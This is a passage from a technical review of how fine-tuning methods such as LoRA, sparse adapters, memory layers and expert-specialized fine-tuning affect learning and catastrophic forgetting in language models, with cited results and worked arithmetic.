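Here the frozen matrix W is m × n, B is m × r, and A is r × n. The rank r is a small number the developer chooses before training, and the constant α sets the scale of the change. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain r(m + n) numbers, whereas W contains mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.8% as many.

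The product BA is a sum of r terms, each pairing a row a of A with a column b of B. The dot product a·x measures how much of an input x lies along the direction a, and the layer adds that number times b to its output. The output of a rank-16 adapter therefore depends on only 16 such measurements of its input.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. The gradient for A has B as a factor, so it is also zero at first, and the first step changes only B.

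A low-rank update still changes the whole weight matrix. Each entry of BA is the dot product of a row of B and a column of A, which is almost never exactly zero, so merging even a rank-1 adapter with 8,192 numbers into W alters all 16.8 million entries. The adapter also alters the layer's output for every input, unless the input is perpendicular to every row of A. The rows start out random, so nothing keeps them away from directions that old inputs use.

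Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASculpt*, tried to make the merged change sparse. Zeros in A and B don't guarantee this. If a share s_A of A's entries and a share s_B of B's are non-zero, the expected non-zero share of BA is

1 − (1 − s_A s_B)^r

At rank 16, keeping half the entries in each factor leaves 99% of the update BA non-zero, while keeping 5% leaves about 4%. LoRASculpt trains the adapter briefly, removes its smallest entries and continues training the rest. It also penalizes changes to weights that are large in the pretrained model. Liang and colleagues report better results on both new and old tasks in models that handle images and text, while keeping at most 5% of the entries.

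### When LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B. They trained it either on billions of tokens of raw text, which resembles further pretraining, or on much smaller sets of questions and answers. These are the best scores each method reached on a programming or mathematics benchmark:

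| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens, repeated | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens, repeated | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA needed 20 billion tokens of raw code to perform about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. When trained on the question sets, it matched full fine-tuning, but only at a high rank. After four passes through the programming questions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

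*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, covers a much wider range of settings. They tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture of experts, and searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition. For supervised fine-tuning, they used one instruction dataset and one reasoning dataset, and measured loss instead of benchmark scores.

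High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with the loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Each lower rank followed that curve for a while and then fell behind, and this happened later for higher ranks. After that point LoRA kept learning, but more slowly. In most fine-tuning, then, LoRA can make as much progress per step as full fine-tuning, with about two-thirds of the arithmetic.

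This parity depends on several settings. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and a fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, the factor seemed closer to 15, probably because B starts at zero and the adapter takes time to build up. Thinking Machines has no explanation for the factor of ten. It tried to derive the factor but got the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and the α of 32 it used.

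The best learning rate hardly depends on the rank r, varying by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The 1/r scaling factor can explain this. It makes the adapter's update, (1/r)BA, an average of r terms. At the first step, all the terms have the same expected change, so adding more of them doesn't make the average change larger.

Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap in loss between the two methods widened as the batch grew, and a higher rank did not close it. This is probably because training a product of two matrices is a different optimization problem from training the matrix itself. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

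Where the adapters are placed matters more. Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines found this clearly worse than adapting the feed-forward blocks, even with nearly equal numbers of trainable weights (0.25 billion in attention at rank 256, against 0.24 billion in the feed-forward blocks at rank 128). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones didn't help further. One possible reason is that the layers with the most weights, which in these models are the feed-forward layers, contribute most to the dot product in the first-order formula. Adapters that leave them out can't match full fine-tuning even at the start of training.

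### Counting bits

Thinking Machines explains when LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning by comparing the information in the training data with what an adapter can store. Earlier experiments with synthetic data suggest that networks can store about 2 bits per weight. Memorizing a text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token, judging by the typical loss on the first pass through the data.

A rough capacity estimate from these figures fits the raw-code result of Biderman and colleagues. At rank 256, Llama 2 7B has about 640 million trainable weights, which can hold about 1.3 billion bits, and the training data was 20 billion tokens. The estimate fits the result for programming questions less well. At rank 64, the adapter can hold about 320 million bits, which should be ample for 73 million tokens, but LoRA still scored well below full fine-tuning. The figure of 2 bits per weight describes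 what a network can hold after very long training, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly an adapter learns.

In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report results that capacity explains even less well. They trained three models of 1 to 3 billion weights on counterfactual statements, and full fine-tuning beat every LoRA rank by at least four points. The largest model's scores did not rise steadily with rank, as they should have if capacity were the reason. It scored 70.6% at rank 8, 61.3% at rank 32 and 70.9% at rank 128, against 76.5% for full fine-tuning. On medical exam questions, rank 128 beat full fine-tuning for all three models, by two to four points, and on database queries the methods were about level. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* offers a possible reason. It found that LoRA favours features already common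 in pretraining data, which might help with medicine and hinder the learning of statements that contradict that data.

The rank a task needs cannot be inferred from the rank of a full update. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code produced weight changes with 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank. Tang and colleagues took fully fine-tuned models and replaced the change in each weight matrix with its best rank-128 approximation. This typically removed 45 to 64% of the change, measured by squared size, but only 9 to 15% of the improvement in score.

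The capacity argument is most striking for reinforcement learning. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Training on one set used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each, or about 320,000 episodes. If each episode provides one bit of information, the model had to absorb at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million weights.

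The one-bit figure comes from the form of the update. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, move the weights after each sampled answer by an amount proportional to

G = S × Adv

S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Adv, the advantage, is a single number for how much better the reward was than expected. S depends only on the model and its own answer, so any new information about what earns a reward must come from Adv. An advantage with K possible values carries at most log₂K bits, so a right-or-wrong grade gives at most one bit.

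A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, each grade carries 0.47 bits on average, and the total falls to about 150,000 bits. Comparing each answer with the average for its problem, as Thinking Machines did, adds no information, because the 32 advantages are calculated from the 32 grades. But a reward with 256 distinguishable levels could carry 8 bits, for a total of 2.6 million, only slightly less than 3 million weights would hold at one bit each. Methods that grade every step, or train the model to predict its environment, could provide even more. Thinking Machines accepts that the one-bit figure may hold only for policy gradients.

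A bigger gap in the argument is that it counts how much the model learns about the reward, not how complex the resulting change in behaviour is. S can be a complicated, high-rank direction even when Adv is a single bit. Enough storage doesn't guarantee that a rank-1 matrix can express a useful change, or that training will find it. The evidence for both comes from the experiments, which Thinking Machines repeated with Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set of problems. Training progressed almost identically for all ranks and for full fine-tuning.

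Later work went much lower. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can shrink an adapter to a single trained number and still performed strongly at extremely small sizes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives its formula:

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest directions of the frozen matrix, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Thirteen 32-bit numbers hold 416 bits, so the estimate of 320,000 was probably much too high. The pretrained model presumably had most of the ability already, and training made the model more likely to use it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* also finds that supervised learning has to absorb far more information, so these tiny adapters shouldn't be expected to teach a model new facts.

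### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman and colleagues also measured how well the models kept old abilities, using the average score on three benchmarks of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and rank-64 LoRA scored 50.9%. After training on raw code, full fine-tuning scored 54.5% and rank-256 LoRA scored 61.7%. With mathematics, the difference at rank 256 was less than one point for both kinds of data. LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, but full fine-tuning was better on balance for mathematics.

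Those plots used one learning rate per method, the one that gave the best learning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) included every rate from its search and reached the opposite conclusion. For any LoRA model they trained, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced the earlier result. This objection is serious because lowering the learning rate is the easiest way to reduce forgetting. However, their only comparison on a 7-billion-weight model used mathematics questions, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning slightly better. LoRA's advantage for code at that size has not yet been tested across learning rates in this way.

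Part of LoRA's protection against forgetting may come from usually leaving the output head frozen. A language model's output head has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Every training step slightly adjusts the rows of all the wrong tokens to make those tokens less likely. If the new text never contains a token, its row receives only these small pushes, and Adam enlarges them into nearly full-sized steps because they always point in a similar direction. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Korean text with a rank-16 adapter. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA reduced forgetting by only 12% and learned 27% less. When they also trained the output head at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold.

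Low rank does protect a model from severe damage at LoRA's high learning rates. When Han and colleagues froze the head of a different model, TinyLlama, and trained everything else at LoRA's learning rate, the loss on old text rose by 5.13, compared with 0.06 for LoRA. However, full fine-tuning doesn't need such a high rate.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also leaves a recognizable mark on the weights. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. The directions are the singular vectors, and the strongest terms have the most influence on what the matrix does. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these terms before and after training. They call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

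maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. An intruder can have a low similarity to all of them even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, LoRA produced intruders in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. At rank 2,048, after training on mathematics, LoRA produced none either. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute the difference to the strength of the update in each layer. A low-rank update concentrates its strength in a few directions, and when that strength exceeds a threshold that depends on the layer's original singular values, a new leading direction appears. Full fine-tuning spreads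 its update over so many directions that it stays far below the threshold.

The number of intruders is strongly linked to forgetting in small models. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, at several learning rates and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text. The correlation was 0.59 in Llama 2 7B. Higher learning rates and longer training increase both quantities, so the correlation alone doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting.

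A direct intervention gives better evidence. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a Llama model trained on mathematics and shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Xie and Alanwar found that, for updates of equal size, the forgetting came from layers that had crossed the threshold. Limiting the strength of updates accordingly reduced forgetting by 62% in their most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task.

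Intruder dimensions can't explain all forgetting, because in many of the comparisons by Shuttleworth and colleagues, full fine-tuning produced none and still forgot more than LoRA. Intruder dimensions do account for a good part of the damage that LoRA does, and they explain why a badly tuned adapter can forget more than full fine-tuning.

### Training on one task after another

Intruders accumulate if a developer keeps merging adapters into the same model. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter into the model after each task and training a new adapter for the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally good on the first task, but LoRA then lost its earlier abilities much faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst.

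Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test on two image classifiers with four tasks: birds, land use, natural scenes and sports. They measured forgetting as the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | Trained weights, smaller model | Forgetting, smaller model | Trained weights, larger model | Forgetting, larger model |
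|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.8 million | 7.4 | 303.3 million | 6.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 313,000 | 14.9 | 835,000 | 2.3 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 313,000 | 20.9 | 835,000 | 23.4 |
| LoRETTA | 57,000 | 7.2 | 132,000 | 3.4 |
| WeGeFT | 54,000 | 7.5 | 65,000 | 2.9 |

PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that trains the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix. LoRETTA builds its update from a chain of small tensors, and WeGeFT keeps its update within the space that the pretrained weights span. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that when a method confines all tasks to the same small subspace, their updates have to share directions and so interfere. PiSSA fits this explanation well, since many tasks depend on the directions it trains. The explanation also fits the finding that a higher rank reduced LoRA's forgetting in the smaller model.

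The larger model's results fit this pattern less well, because rank-8 LoRA forgot a third as much as full fine-tuning in that model. LoRETTA and WeGeFT also did well with even fewer trained weights. These results show that the choice of subspace can matter more than its size, but the study covers only one sequence of four tasks and doesn't measure how much the updates for different tasks overlapped.

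### Separate and orthogonal adapters

The surest way to stop adapters from interfering is never to merge them. A developer can train one adapter per task on the same frozen model and load only the relevant one. Training a new adapter can't affect the others, and removing them all restores the original model exactly. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend this for continual learning. Modern servers can run many adapters on one copy of the base model.

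If each task has its own adapter, something has to choose which one to use. Either the user provides a task label, or a router, usually a small classifier, predicts the task from the input. Suppose the right adapter gives 90% accuracy and a wrong one 40%. A router that is right 95% of the time lowers overall accuracy to 87.5%, although no old weight has changed. An input may also need skills from two adapters. Storage grows with every task, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, and training on one task can't improve another. Mixture methods reduce these problems by sharing a pool of adapters and combining several for each input, but sharing can bring back interference between tasks.

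Orthogonal adapters are designed to work without a router. O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a penalty that encourages the rows of each new A matrix to be perpendicular to those of earlier tasks, so that all the adapters can stay active together. At rank 16, a layer with 4,096 inputs can hold at most 256 fully orthogonal adapters.

However, perpendicular adapters can still interfere with each other. In the three-weight network, suppose the adapter for task A has the single row (1, 0, 0) and the new one has (0, 0, 1). The rows are perpendicular, but the third entry of the old input x_A = (1, 0, 1) still activates the new adapter. To protect task A completely, the new adapter's rows must be perpendicular to the old inputs, as in gradient projection. The old adapter's rows are only a rough substitute for those inputs.

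### Sparse adapters

An adapter doesn't have to be low-rank to be small. Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, train a matrix of changes with no limit on its rank and then remove most of its entries. Their method, RIGSA, uses

W′ = W + αΔW

where ΔW starts out random and α is a trainable number that starts at one millionth, so the model initially behaves almost as before. After a round of training, RIGSA keeps the largest entries among those that haven't changed sign, returns them to their starting values, sets the others permanently to zero and trains again. The final adapter has 3.46% of the original number of trainable weights.

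Retault and Berreby taught SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, to recognize handwritten digits from grids of numbers, a task on which it had scored no better than chance. RIGSA reached 98.4%, and QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a base model compressed to 4 bits, reached 99.5%. RIGSA did not clearly lower the model's score on school mathematics problems, but QLoRA lowered it from 19.9% to 14.2% at rank 16 and to 11.1% at rank 1.

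The comparison isn't a fair test of low rank against sparsity. Compression alone had cut the mathematics score from 43.7% to 19.9%, and QLoRA made four passes through the data, while each round of RIGSA made one. Retault and Berreby also ran each benchmark only once. Training with a random mask of the same size caused about as little forgetting as RIGSA, so RIGSA's elaborate selection may have contributed nothing to retention, much as in the earlier experiments with masks.

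## Can a network be built so that each input updates only its own parameters?

This is partly possible. A memory layer reads only a few entries of a large table for each token, and training only the entries that a new text uses unusually often causes far less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Mixtures of experts divide the weights more coarsely. They protect old abilities less well because every input still passes through the same routers and attention layers.

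### How a memory layer works

Memory layers replace some of a transformer's feed-forward blocks. Each contains a table of slots, and each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For every token, the layer goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the token's activations by a matrix to produce a query.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with the keys and keeps the k slots with the largest results.
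3. A softmax turns these k results into weights sᵢ that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values of the chosen slots in those proportions, y = Σ sᵢvᵢ, and a gate that depends on the token scales the result.

If k is 2 and the best dot products are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and no other slot has any effect. Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds its keys from two lists of 1,000 half-keys, which combine in a million ways. It then needs only 2,000 comparisons and a short search among combinations of the best halves.

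Lin and colleagues trained a model with one such layer. The layer has a million slots of 1,024 numbers each, or about a billion weights in the values alone. Four heads, each with its own query, read 32 slots each. One head therefore uses 32,768 value weights per token, whereas the feed-forward block that the layer replaced used all 50 million of its weights.

Slots outside the top k have a weight of exactly zero, so their values receive no gradient. This separates the updates from different inputs much more cleanly than an ordinary network does.

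Lin and colleagues train only the values and freeze everything else, including the keys and the layers below. The model therefore reads the same slots for a given text after training as before, and its outputs for that text can change only if training altered one of those slots.

### Choosing the slots to train

A token reads few slots, but a batch can read from a thousand to a million. Some of these serve general purposes, such as grammar, and changing them would affect all kinds of text. Sparse memory finetuning uses TF-IDF to find the slots that are specific to the batch. Search engines use this formula to find words that are common in one document and rare in others.

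Before training, the method records which slots the model reads on each of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. During training, it counts how often the current batch reads each slot, c(i), and calculates

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(1,000 + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

where b(i) is the number of background batches that read slot i at least once. Only the t slots with the highest scores receive a gradient, though all the slots that the batch reads still contribute to the output. The method makes a new choice for every batch, so it doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins.

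Here is an invented example with one slot that the model uses for most text and one that it uses mainly for the new fact:

| Slot | Share of the batch's reads | Background batches that read it | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2% | 950 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Specific | 0.5% | 9 | 4.6 | 0.023 |

The batch reads the general slot four times as often as the specific slot, so ranking by raw counts would select the general slot for training first. TF-IDF scores the specific slot about 22 times higher than the general one.

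### Learning 1,000 facts

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA as statements and taught them one at a time to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of a single fact, and t was 500, or 0.05% of the table. They tested the model's old knowledge with NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. They scored its answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

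The NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. The model without the memory layer scored only about 0.14 before training, so a fall of 89% is a loss of about 0.12.

The sparse method also used a different optimizer, SGD instead of AdamW, but it still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. LoRA forgot less with SGD than with AdamW, but it also learned less. Its best SGD run scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method, and its NaturalQuestions score fell from 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of about a third. A good part of LoRA's 71% loss therefore came from making it learn as many facts as the sparse method.

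In the test on Wikipedia articles, each batch held machine-written variations of one chunk of text, and t rose to 10,000 because there was more to learn from each batch. Full fine-tuning and LoRA performed much better with this varied text than with isolated facts. They matched the sparse method on questions about the articles but still caused much more forgetting.

The memory layer alone doesn't provide this protection. The model with the layer forgot far more when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights than when they trained only the memory. Training every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than training only the top t, and the model learned no more. Choosing the t slots by raw counts also caused more forgetting. With only 50 trainable slots, ranking by raw counts was clearly worse for both learning and forgetting.

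They also estimated how many slots a fact occupies by counting those that the question and all the paraphrases had in common. There were usually 100 to 500, and training a small fraction of them could be enough for the model to answer the question. A fact about a swimmer's four-year ban had 477 shared slots, and training only 25 was enough.

The choice of background text determines which slots the method protects. Forgetting rose significantly when the TriviaQA facts themselves served as the background, because slots that matter for other kinds of text no longer counted as common. NaturalQuestions worked about as well as web text. A developer who wants to preserve a behavior that rarely appears in web text, such as a particular style of answering, would probably have to include examples of it in the background data.

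All of this evidence comes from one fairly small model learning facts, and a developer can often let a model search for new facts instead of training it on them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope the method will extend to skills such as programming, where searching is less useful, but they did not test that.

### Adding memory to an existing model

The fact-editing method MEMOIR makes its updates input-specific by computing a mask from each input. Sparse memory finetuning instead needs the table in a memory layer, and most existing language models have no memory layers. In 2026, four researchers published two studies in which they added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights.

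In the first, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues replaced three feed-forward blocks with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations before teaching it any new facts. The model then learned quickly with the sparse method, while with full fine-tuning it learned little and still got worse at mathematics. Full fine-tuning did badly on both counts, probably because its settings were poor, so the comparison isn't strong evidence for the sparse method.

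They also tried another score for choosing slots,

score(i) = p(i) × log[p(i) / p₀(i)]

where p(i) is the slot's share of the reads in the current batch and p₀(i) is its share in the background. These scores add up to the KL divergence between the two distributions of reads. The KL score caused slightly more forgetting than TF-IDF when the model learned from TriviaQA, but it worked better with SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

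The second study, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), has much better measurements. It trained the model on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions and also tested a version that kept the original feed-forward blocks and added the memory's output to theirs. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

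| Method | Medical exam accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces blocks, KL score | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added to blocks, KL score | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added to blocks, TF-IDF score | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

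Replacing blocks in a finished model does too much damage. Adding memory beside the existing blocks preserved both old abilities, but the model gained only about half as much on the exam as it did with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Each method was tested at only one learning rate, so these results don't show that adding memory gives a better trade-off.

The perplexity after adding memory was lower than the original model's. The earlier training on conversations could have caused this, but the medical questions are unlikely to have. Gupta and colleagues say they did not separate the effect of the conversation training from that of sparse updates.

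The updates were also much less sparse than in the original method. Each step trained 512 of the 16,384 slots in each layer, about 3%, or 60 times the share that Lin and colleagues trained for each fact. Over 11,250 steps, the average slot would be trained about 350 times. In the original experiment, training 500 slots at each of 1,000 steps could update at most half the table.

TF-IDF ignores how often each background batch reads a slot, whereas the KL score in this second study uses the total number of reads. If every background batch reads a slot exactly once and the current batch reads it heavily, TF-IDF gives the slot a score of zero, but the KL score would rank it highly. This may explain why the model learned more with the KL score in this study. The model also lost slightly more on TriviaQA with that score, possibly because some of the heavily read slots held general knowledge.

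### Training only the relevant experts

Mixtures of experts are far more common than memory layers in current large models. They replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router compares each token's activations with a vector for each expert and sends the token to the few experts that match best. An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient. A memory layer resembles a mixture with a million tiny experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture of experts with 15.7 billion weights, has 66 experts per layer. Every token uses two of these, called shared experts, and the router chooses six of the other 64.

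In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this model uses quite different experts for different tasks. Two samples of text from the same task shared nearly all of their six most-used experts, while samples from different tasks shared almost none. The researchers, most of them at DeepSeek, based a method called expert-specialized fine-tuning on this observation.

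The method runs 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens from the new task through the model and calculates each expert's share of the router's choices, or its average router score. In each layer, it selects experts from the highest-ranked down until their combined share reaches a threshold, which is 20% for the version that counts choices. If the top three experts receive 9%, 7% and 5% of the choices, it trains those three. Tokens can still go to any expert, but the other experts, the router and the attention layers stay frozen.

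Wang and colleagues applied the method separately to six kinds of task, including mathematics, legal judgments and translation from Cherokee. They measured forgetting with seven general benchmarks and also tried training other parts of the model:

| Weights trained | Number trained | Average on new tasks | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 | 62.4 |
| All | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |
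| Relevant experts | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Shared experts | 0.45 billion | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| Shared experts, attention, routers and embeddings | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |

LoRA at rank 8 scored 44.9 on the new tasks and 59.1 on the general benchmarks, worse on both than training the relevant experts.

Training the relevant experts changed about as many weights as training the weights that every token uses, and taught the new tasks about equally well. Training the experts lowered the general score by 0.9 points, while training the shared weights lowered it by 2.4. This is fairly direct evidence that the location of an update matters, though the differences are small and come from one model.

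Choosing experts at random lowered the average on new tasks by 2.8 points, with more than half of the drop coming from Cherokee translation. Random masks over individual weights did better in earlier experiments, probably because a randomly chosen expert may receive hardly any of the new task's tokens and so has little to learn from. The method also depends on having many small experts. When Wang and colleagues tied experts together in groups to imitate a coarser model, the method's performance fell more than that of full fine-tuning.

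Expert-specialized fine-tuning does worse on mixed data. In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a single model on all six kinds of task. The model averaged 46.8 on the new tasks and 58.4 on the general benchmarks, compared with 49.4 and 61.5 for separate models. That was still better than full fine-tuning on the same mixture, which scored 46.6 and 55.5. The paper's own method reached 51.6 and 62.4. It restricts each batch to the experts for that batch's domain, copies experts that several domains need, and freezes the router for the last 30% of training. It requires a domain label for the training data, which a continuous stream of new text wouldn't have.

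Restricting updates to chosen experts can make an even larger difference in unlearning, which trains a model to lose unwanted knowledge. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that after unlearning with unrestricted updates, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 23% on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, about what guessing would give. It scored 57% when only the experts most involved in the unwanted knowledge could change. The same restriction raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score from 37% to 53%.

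### Why a frozen router still changes its choices

A router can stop sending old text to the right experts even if those experts haven't changed. The simplest cause is training the router. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a mixture of LoRA adapters to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, and trained it on eight tasks in a row. After each task, they ran the first task's test questions through the router again, and its choices moved steadily further from the original ones.

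They then tested whether wrong routing explained all the forgetting. After each later task, they froze the experts and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy on that task still didn't return to its original level, so the experts had lost some of the ability too. Adding a rule that keeps the router's choices stable for old inputs raised the average final accuracy across the eight tasks from 50.6% to 61.3%. Limiting changes in the experts raised it to 65.9%, and temporarily freezing some of them raised it to 66.8%.

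Some of this forgetting was superficial. The first task required a capital letter as the answer, and the second had mostly lowercase answers. After the second task, 70.6% of the answers that were correct in substance counted as wrong only because the letter was lowercase. The score recovered after the third task, which had many capitalized answers, and fell again after another task with lowercase ones.

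Freezing the router's weights, as expert-specialized fine-tuning does, is not enough to keep its choices fixed. *GRIP* (2026), which analyzes unlearning in Qwen3-30B-A3B, explains that those choices also depend on the activations that reach the router, which change when training alters experts in earlier layers. Suppose the router gives two experts scores of 1.00 and 0.98 for a token, and only the higher-scoring expert processes it. If the activations drift enough to raise the second score to 1.01, the token goes to the other expert, and the layer's output may change abruptly even though neither expert has changed.

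The single memory layer of Lin and colleagues avoids this problem because nothing below it changes. The retrofitted Qwen model still has it, because training the lowest of its three memory layers can change which slots the other two read.

### Shared attention

Attention layers are another shared route for interference. In a normal mixture of experts, only the feed-forward blocks are divided, so every token goes through the same attention weights. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, measured how much this matters by comparing three models that predicted ordinary text about equally well:

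- a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights
- a mixture of experts
- NESTOR, their own design, in which a router also chooses among eight sets of attention weights, each with its own experts.

They trained each model separately on books, mathematics, code and German text, updating all weights except those in the routers. The three models' average improvements on the new text were within 1% of each other, so their forgetting is easy to compare. The dense model forgot 21% more than the mixture of experts, and NESTOR forgot 3% less.

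Dividing the feed-forward weights helped moderately, and dividing the attention weights as well added very little. Mixing in old data had a much larger effect. When a quarter of the tokens came from the pretraining data, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, while the improvement on new text shrank by about 6%.

Chu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with one layer, that shared attention can cause forgetting by itself. In this model, a matrix called the value map transforms the information that attention collects before the experts receive it. Training on one kind of text changes this matrix, which changes what the experts for every other kind of text receive. Forgetting is worse when the two kinds of text depend on similar directions. At first it grows in proportion to the square of the training time, as the curvature term predicts for a task the network has fully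 learned.

In the simplified model, this damage disappears if each kind of text has its own attention weights. The real NESTOR is far from that separation, because each token uses at least three of the eight sets of weights, and all eight in the last block. That could be why it forgot only 3% less.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, argue that attention causes forgetting for a different reason. Attention heads collect different information, such as the topic of a text or the position of a word, and the layer merges their outputs into one vector. The router uses this vector to choose an expert, so it sends tokens with many different combinations of features to the same expert.

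They measured the mixing with an effective number of combinations,

N = 1 / Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of an expert's old-task tokens that have combination c. Four equally common combinations give N = 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the tokens and the other three for 10% each, N is only 1.9. Experts with a higher N had larger increases in loss on old tasks after further training.

The link between mixing and forgetting is not fully explained. Chen and colleagues show that different combinations produce nearly perpendicular gradients, but by the first-order formula, a training step on one combination would then have almost no effect on the loss for another. Their theorem derives forgetting from mixing by assuming that a training step is sufficiently likely to harm the combinations it doesn't suit.

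To fix this, they split the vector into slices and gave each slice its own router and experts. They trained versions of Qwen3 on eight tasks in turn and measured the average change in score on earlier tasks. With 0.6 billion weights, scores fell by 11.2 points for an ordinary mixture of experts and 4.5 for the new design. The ordinary mixture had far fewer possible routes, so they also tested one with the same number of weights and about as many routes as the new design (65,780 against 65,536), and it still lost 9.3 points. The advantage nearly disappeared with 8 billion weights, where the ordinary mixture lost 5.5 points and the new design lost 5.1.

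### When tasks outnumber experts

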